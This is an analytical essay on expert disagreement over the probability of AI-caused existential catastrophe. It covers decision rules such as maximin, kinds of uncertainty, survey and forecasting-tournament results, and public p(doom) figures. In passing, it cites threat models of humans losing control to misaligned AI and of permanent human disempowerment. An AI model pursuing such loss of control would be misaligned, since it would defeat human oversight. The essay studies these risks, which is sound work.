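# Expert disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe and what it says about deep uncertainty

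## The argument from disagreement to deep uncertainty

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. People who study the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause one disagree by factors of a hundred or more. At the end of an eight-week study in 2023, the median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 0.12% among forecasters sceptical of the danger and 20% among those concerned about it. Both groups answered the same question, which counted extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Elsewhere, people often call their estimate p(doom) and give no definition or date, and published figures range from under 0.01% to over 95%.

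Some might conclude from a spread this wide that nobody knows the probability, and that decisions about AI should therefore be made without one. A regulator who trusts an estimate, whether 0.12% or 20%, can weigh the danger against the benefits of the technology. Without an estimate to trust, the regulator may have reason to consider only the worst that could happen, because philosophers have defended some rules of precaution specifically for choices where no probabilities are available.

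### Maximin and the missing probabilities

The best known of these rules is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 units of value, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, since 6 is better than 5. The usual alternative is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the better circumstances have a probability of 0.99, the first option comes to 6.99 and the second to 14.9, and choosing the first looks absurd. Because maximin makes no use of probabilities, it can be applied when none are available, but it ignores useful information when they are.

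The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for principles of justice that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He thought the rule rational only under three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out. The chooser has no basis, or a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities; the chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures; and every other option has a possible outcome that the chooser could not accept. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, applied these conditions to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. In a later version, Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not trigger the rule.

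Disagreement among forecasters bears on the condition about probabilities, which is loosely worded. Rawls allowed for a "very insecure" basis as well as for none, and Gardiner's parties either lack probability information or "have good reason to doubt" it. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* reports that critics find it unclear whether precaution applies only when the evidence yields no probabilities, or also when it yields poor ones. The second reading is the relevant one for AI, since there are plenty of probability estimates. Anyone who wants to use maximin has to show that these estimates are so unreliable that a decision-maker should set them aside. Ordinary doubt is not enough. A doctor who cannot tell whether a side effect strikes 1% or 3% of patients has an insecure estimate, but would still be foolish to ignore it when prescribing.

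The argument fails if the economist John Harsanyi was right that a rational chooser always has probabilities. He held that someone with no reason to think one outcome likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. In the example above, that gives 6.5 against 10, which favors the riskier option. But the probabilities depend on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is a half. If an analyst splits "no catastrophe" into prosperity and stagnation, it falls to a third, although nobody has learned anything. It is hard to see why a government should base a policy on a number that changes this way.

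One can also overrate the condition. Rawls later gave it a minor role and relied mainly on the other two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and he never thought maximin a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two supports for rules of this kind: ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding pessimistically when one cannot assign sharp probabilities, and risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when one can. Someone who cares about AI catastrophe on grounds of risk-avoidance does not need to show that its probability is unknown.

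### Risk, ignorance and the meanings of probability

The classic distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or by counting past cases, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Decision theorists now use the words slightly differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing under risk knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Someone choosing under uncertainty knows the outcomes but has at best partial or imprecise probabilities, and someone choosing under ignorance does not even know all the possible outcomes.

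Risk analysts also distinguish randomness, which is variation in the world, from ignorance, which is a gap in what someone knows about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. The player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. How the die will land is random, but the player is also ignorant of what is on the other three faces. At least one face and at most four have a star, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A player who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will say 1/3, while one who gives each hidden face an even chance of a star will say 5/12. Both answers are consistent with what the players have seen. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, because there is no record of repeated cases and nobody understands well how a future technology would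 interact with societies and governments.

That description seems to fit AI risk, but whether it leaves AI catastrophe without a probability depends on what "probability" means, and the word has three common meanings.

On a frequency reading, the probability of an event is the share of similar cases in which it happens. Fire insurers can estimate that share from records of many similar houses, but there are no such records of civilisations that have built advanced AI. An analyst must therefore borrow a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate, and every candidate resembles advanced AI only loosely. On this reading, one can doubt that the probability exists whether or not forecasters agree, because their agreement would not supply the missing cases.

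Probability can also mean a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets they would accept. A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent (the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, for example), but two people can start from different numbers without either making a mistake. In this sense, the claim that no probability exists is false, since each forecaster has one, but whether anyone else should act on a forecaster's probability remains an open question.

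The third meaning of probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. A forecaster can therefore be confident and still be wrong about what the evidence supports, which may be one number, a range, or nothing definite. This is the only one of the three meanings on which disagreement between forecasters could be evidence about whether a probability exists, and the argument below uses it throughout.

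### Disagreement as part of the definition

The standard definition of "deep uncertainty" already mentions disagreement, which complicates the argument. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, applies the term where "analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on" the right models of what drives the future, the probabilities to put into those models, or the value of the possible outcomes.

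The "or" in the definition makes disagreement sufficient for deep uncertainty. If a government and the AI companies it regulates cannot agree whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer to 0.12% or to 20%, they face deep uncertainty by definition. But their disagreement does not show what probability, if any, the evidence supports. Suppose an engineer with long records puts the chance of a dam failing at one in ten thousand a year, and the residents below it refuse to believe the figure. The definition applies, even though the records support the engineer's estimate. The definition also does not cover every dispute among forecasters, because they may not be parties to any decision.

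Lempert and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that there is no way of knowing the likelihood of the events that may shape the far future. Their reasons are that a radical invention or a political upheaval could dominate everything else, that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and that analysts cannot check a long-range model against outcomes before they need it. These are serious reasons, but none of them depends on disagreement, and they would apply equally if every forecaster said 5%.

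Lempert and colleagues' explanation of why people disagree somewhat weakens the case for treating disagreement as evidence of deep uncertainty. In disputes such as the one over climate policy, they expect each side to choose subjective probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. Where this happens, the spread of estimates reflects people's preferences at least as much as gaps in the evidence. The disagreement may still be a good reason to look for a policy that all sides can accept, which Lempert and colleagues recommend in place of a single best forecast.

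"The experts disagree, so we face deep uncertainty" can express two claims. The first applies a definition and is hard to dispute. The second is an inference about the evidence, and anyone who wants to meet the probability condition for maximin needs this second claim.

### The evidential argument

The inference runs as follows:

1. Competent people with the same evidence give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by orders of magnitude.
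2. If that evidence supported a probability, competent people who had it would come close to one another.
3. So the evidence supports no probability.
4. So no usable probability exists, meaning no number or narrow range that the evidence supports well enough for a decision to rest on it.

There is good evidence for the disagreement in step 1. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists argued with superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had materially changed the other's views. It is harder to establish that both sides were competent at this question and had the same evidence. A record of good forecasts about elections, or years spent building AI systems, might or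 might not carry over to predicting the fate of humanity in 2100. People who have read the same documents can also interpret them in light of very different experience.

Most of the difficulty, though, lies in step 2. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a very similar result. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational agents must have identical probabilities if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities. (A prior is the probability a person holds before considering the evidence in question.) Persistent disagreement therefore shows that at least one of Aumann's assumptions fails, and the doubtful one is identical priors.

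Two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree widely if they start from different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the new finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 999, and another starts with 25%, or 1 to 3. Both then learn something they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first moves to about 1% and the second to about 77%, and the second person's odds are still 333 times the first's. A great deal of evidence would eventually push both towards the same answer, but a modest amount will not, however competent they are.

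Step 2 is therefore reliable only if the total evidence, including background knowledge, also determines what probability a reasonable person should start from. Some philosophers think it does. For them, a gap between two competent people's estimates is at least a sign that one person has misjudged the evidence or that the evidence is too weak to guide either of them. Those who think reasonable people may start from different probabilities will not infer much from the gap.

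Lohn describes another way a large gap can arise. He divides a person's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. He takes the stated probability to be C/(C + N). Someone with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 will report 0.1%, while someone with the same C but N = 0.0015 will report 25%. The second number is 250 times the first, although the two people agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and differ only on the case against it and on how much they do not know. If each had instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, they would have reported about 25% and 50%. Nobody has asked forecasters for these quantities, and Lohn suspects that real sceptics and worriers also differ over the case for catastrophe. But the example shows that it is risky to infer how much we don't know from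 the size of a spread.

The phrase "no probability" in step 3 is also ambiguous, since it could mean no exact probability or no numerical information at all. The evidence about the half-seen die doesn't support a single probability, but it rules out anything below 1/6 or above 4/6. If the evidence about AI is similar, a decision-maker has no exact probability but has some numerical information, which maximin would not use.

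The four main views of the spread come apart at these points.

| View of the spread | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shows that no usable probability exists | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The estimates can be combined into one | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The range should stand in for a probability | Accept | Accept, for a single number | Accept, for a single number | Accept, but the range still guides the decision |
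| Some forecasters are mistaken | Reject | Can accept | Reject | Reject |

People who combine estimates expect competent forecasters to disagree. Each forecaster has part of the relevant information and makes their own errors, so the estimates can lie far apart even when all the evidence together supports a number that none of them has found. People who think some forecasters are mistaken deny that the two sides are equally competent on this question, or that both have taken in the same evidence. They can accept that competent people would converge and say that the competent forecasters more or less have.

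Some people accept that the probability of AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain for reasons other than the spread of expert estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue mainly that we lack comparable past cases and a theory from which to calculate the probability. They regard widely scattered guesses as the unsurprising result.

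## The published estimates and the questions behind them

Estimates of AI risk come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters, gatherings of people who work on AI safety, and well-known individuals. Few of these people answered the same question. Some gave the chance that everyone dies, some the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and some the chance of an unspecified very bad outcome. Two people who agree on the probability of each outcome can still publish very different numbers because they answered different questions, so part of the spread is not disagreement. Drawing conclusions from the spread requires knowing roughly how large that part is.

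### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It was answered by 2,778 researchers, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 15%. They offered to pay participants and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

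Respondents faced two questions about extinction. For the first, everyone had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. Some estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the likelihood of the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI systems. The rest answered the general question with a hundred-year limit.

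The median answer was 5% on every question except the loss-of-control version, where it was 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

That 10% median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the general outcome. But different people answered the two questions, and their answers differed less than the medians suggest. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control version. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The difference may be due to chance, or naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine.

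A median of 5% also doesn't show how high the more worried half of the researchers put the risk. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the survey with a later one at Harvard University. The half of the respondents who answered 5% or less can have contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to that mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

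The figures have been fairly stable over time. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, although the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level machines moved thirteen years earlier in the same period. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the results of the 2024 round are out but gives no figure for extinction, and papers from 2026 still use the 2023 numbers for comparison.

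Other surveys cover what researchers want done, which is a poor guide to their probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view with a p(doom) of 1% or 50%.

### Forecasters and safety specialists

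The 2022 tournament between specialists and superforecasters produced much lower numbers. Its organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for experts on AI, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for 15 people who study existential risk in general. The medians are uncertain because the groups are small. For the AI experts' median, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, which reflects how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the individual experts disagreed.

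The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since set up a standing panel called LEAP. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel answers monthly surveys, and its organisers compare the answers of experts, such as computer scientists, economists and technologists, with those of the public. Superforecasters also take part.

Wave 9 of the panel, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance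 of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not mention AI, so these are not strictly estimates of AI risk. One respondent thought extinction would be hard to bring about and was mainly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Some people in the field also objected that the guest list favoured one school of thought.

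| Source | Date | Who answered | Question | Horizon | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome, supposing machines come to outperform humans at every task | Long run | 5% | Mean 9%; 38% gave 10% or more |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Mean 16.2%; 47% gave 10% or more |
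| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% | 51% gave 10% or more |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% | 41% gave 10% or more |
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10% to 0.75% |
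| 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49% to 10% |
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | 15 general existential-risk experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 4.75% | 95% interval for the median: 1.9% to 14% |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14% to 50%; full range 5% to 95% |
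| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |

### Figures from named individuals

The most publicized estimates come from individuals, and most of them are vague about the event. An exception is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His estimate specifies an event, a deadline and a lower bound, and it concerns future systems. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays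 a BBC report, adds that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about where self-improving AI might soon lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given figures of up to 25% for a catastrophe rather than for extinction. In 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...". Neither estimate includes a date, and a catastrophe on that scale could leave most people alive. Axios nevertheless lists the 25% beside other people's estimates of extinction.

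The same difficulty arises with the estimate from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who in 2023 spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, but it does not quote his statement.

Published sources give two different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Axios reports a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates includes both, with 50% as Hinton's own impression and 10–20% as his view after taking other people's opinions into account. A reader who sees the two figures separately might think that Hinton changed his mind, or that they came from two people.

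Some of the highest estimates are conditional. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this figure and one of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Lists of p(doom) give the lowest estimate, under 0.01%, to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the highest, over 95%, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky argued that if people build superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. Someone who accepted that argument but expected governments to prevent such AI could still have a low p(doom).

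The people on these lists were chosen because they are prominent and were willing to give a number, so they are not a sample of any population, and others who are just as worried are missing from them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned of "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Meaningful risk" could mean 5% or 50%. A stated number may not be much more precise. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

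### How much of the spread the questions explain

The estimates depend substantially on which event is being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% for extinction from AI and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%. Both groups therefore gave the less severe event four to six times the probability. Lowering the threshold further has a much larger effect. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

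The effect of the word "disempowerment" is harder to judge because people read it differently. At the 2026 summit, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if it contained no humans like today's. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace accepts that nobody can tell how much of the researchers' 5% is literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster. News reports that present the 5% as the chance of human extinction may therefore overstate what the researchers believe.

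A deadline changes the estimates a great deal only if it is very near. When Grace and colleagues added "within the next 100 years" to the question, 41% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% when there was no deadline, and the median was the same. LEAP's forecasts double between 2050 and 2100, from 1% to 2% in the slow scenario and from 5% to 10% in the rapid one. For 2030, the median expert gave much lower probabilities, 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

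This makes some of the individual figures look more extreme. Hubinger put the chance that everyone dies within ten years at over 10%. The LEAP experts gave a similar figure, 10%, for the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Their median for that smaller disaster by 2050, well after Hubinger's deadline, is 5%.

An estimate can depend as much on the conditions a question assumes as on the event it asks about. LEAP's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster can get an unconditional probability by averaging the conditional ones, each weighted by the chance that its condition holds. Someone might give catastrophe a 90% chance if companies build superhuman AI this century, and no chance otherwise. Their p(doom) would be 45% if they think there is a 50% chance that companies will build it, and 9% if they think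 the chance is 10%.

For a LEAP figure from 2025, panelists forecast what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23%. This was first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress, which is the weight needed for this calculation, and was later corrected. The two quantities can differ widely. If every panelist were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid, the forecast share would be 23% and the probability of rapid progress would be zero. Using the misreported figure to average LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts for 2100 would give a chance of catastrophe of about 4%, which any or all of the panelists may not have believed.

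The format of a question also affects the answers. Researchers gave "extremely bad" a mean probability of 9% when dividing 100% among five outcomes, but gave 16.2% on the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The first number should, if anything, have been higher, because researchers had to suppose that very capable machines exist, and "extremely bad" could cover other disasters too. Perhaps people give less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. The survey's questions about timing show a larger effect of this kind. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but put the date at 2116 when asked about every occupation. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

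Grace and colleagues cite a more alarming result from members of the public, an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. If AI researchers were as easily influenced, how the question is asked could account for almost any spread in their estimates.

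Grace doubts that they are. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and these answers are very unlikely to all be distorted versions of tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. Grace also notes that she knows of only one case where the effect has appeared. These are good reasons to trust the 5% as a rough statement of what the researchers think, but they apply less well to the lowest answers. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% entries stand for small fractions of a percent. If so, the survey understates how much the researchers disagree.

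### Who answers

A survey's median depends partly on who chooses to answer. The Harvard survey put a slightly altered version of the general question to the audience of a public event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. But the survey also took place more than two years after the researchers' survey, asked people to choose a range instead of filling in a blank, and specified that AI development would be unimpeded.

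*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collects answers to the same question from 241 models by 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, some of it about this subject, so their answers add little independent evidence.

Selection bias is a smaller problem for the researchers' survey than its 15% response rate suggests. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%, so that figure is unlikely to be the result of people already very worried about AI choosing to respond.

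If researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, the 47% of respondents who gave such answers to the general question would represent about 23% of all researchers. The survey would then be seriously wrong, but a substantial minority of the field would still hold such estimates. The direction of any bias is also not obvious. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

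People go to a summit on existential risk because they think the risk is high enough to work on. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the existential-risk experts in the tournament. This selection probably explains much of the gap between the summit's median of 25% and the researchers' 5%, but not why any individual at the summit believes what they do. If the organisers had invited a representative group, the median would have fallen, but the people who said 70% would still disagree with the people who said 5%.

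### What is left when the question is the same

The effect of the questions on the estimates can be roughly calculated. Asking about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity instead of extinction multiplies the probability by about five, extending the deadline from 2050 to 2100 by about two, and assuming rapid instead of slow progress by about five. If these factors can be multiplied, they come to fifty, so the same person could consistently give 0.4% for extinction by 2050 if progress is slow and 20% for catastrophe by 2100 if it is rapid. A fiftyfold gap between two headline estimates may therefore reflect no disagreement. The figure of fifty is only an order of magnitude, because the three factors come from the medians of different groups.

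Few of the published figures differ in all of these ways at once, however. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the summit's 25% have the same deadline, and neither assumes a particular speed of progress, yet the second is about 66 times the first. The summit's question covered disempowerment and causes other than AI. If this accounts for a factor of five, a factor of about thirteen remains. Nobody has asked a large group of people about extinction and disempowerment separately, so the difference in questions could account for more, but it would have to account for a factor of about 66 to close the gap.

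Comparing one group's answers to the same question is a better test. On the question about five outcomes, 42% of the AI researchers gave less than 5% to an extremely bad result, and 38% gave it 10% or more. Nearly two-thirds gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones.

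Nearly everyone at the summit had reason to take the danger seriously, but their answers ran from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Differences in how people understood "disempowerment" must account for some of this spread. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so these expectations explain little of the spread.

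The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, which left less room for people to read the question differently. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates from the experts and superforecasters combined ran from about one in a million to 37%. The ratio between those numbers, nearly 400,000, overstates the disagreement for some purposes. A government might respond to one in a million and one in a hundred thousand in the same way, though it would find it much harder to respond that way to 37%.

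## The view that the spread shows there is no usable probability

The participants in the 2022 tournament answered a precise question after months of discussion, and their estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude. A natural explanation is that they had almost no evidence to base them on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence. In their view, a forecaster could convince a sceptic only by counting past cases, calculating from a trusted model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, and they think each of these fails for extinction from AI.

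### Past cases, models and judgment

Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and must decide whether "similar" means living in the same city, being the same age or driving the same kind of car. No choice is uniquely correct, which is known as the reference class problem. The problem is minor for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

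For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. The choice of class also matters far more than it does for cars, because an analyst would find no technologies that have wiped out humanity but many species that have suffered from the arrival of a more intelligent one.

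A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. They can extend that relation to estimate how often much larger asteroids strike. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these estimates give a probability that a sceptic can check. Narayanan and Kapoor think the method works only because an impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do about it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

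Existing models of AI risk tend to support this view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four components, but nobody had asked experts to estimate these, so the values are "rough numerical guesses". *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out five conditions that any model must meet to help evaluate arguments for extinction from a misaligned AI, and warns that these conditions make the risk hard to assess properly. Experiments would not easily solve this problem, because they typically require building powerful AI, which would increase any risk that exists.

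Without a theory, an analyst does not know which probabilities to multiply. Suppose that six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and that each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. If instead six things must all go right for humanity to avoid a catastrophe, again with an 80% chance each, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Joseph Carlsmith, who put probabilities on a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), noted that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final number. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound.

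The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and each estimate reflects one person's view of many uncertain factors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective probability needs support from past cases or a theory as much as any other probability does, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining that support. They read the reasons that participants in the tournament gave and found speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster.

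Forecasters could instead point to their past accuracy. But if someone with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would not prepare for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that no realistic track record could show whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events. Even people who give numbers can doubt them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

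The list of three is more complete than it looks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers techniques ranging from opinion polls and structured interviews with experts to toy models and fault trees (which trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it). Polls and interviews collect judgments, while toy models and fault trees are simple theories. A bigger problem for the argument is that these methods can be combined, as the asteroid estimate combines observation with physics. A loose analogy, a rough model and an experienced forecaster's judgment might together rule out some probabilities, even if each is unconvincing alone.

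### What the spread adds

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if forecasters agreed, since they could all be making the same guess. The spread is further evidence for it, because we would expect people with no basis for their estimates to give widely different ones. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave a figure close to zero.

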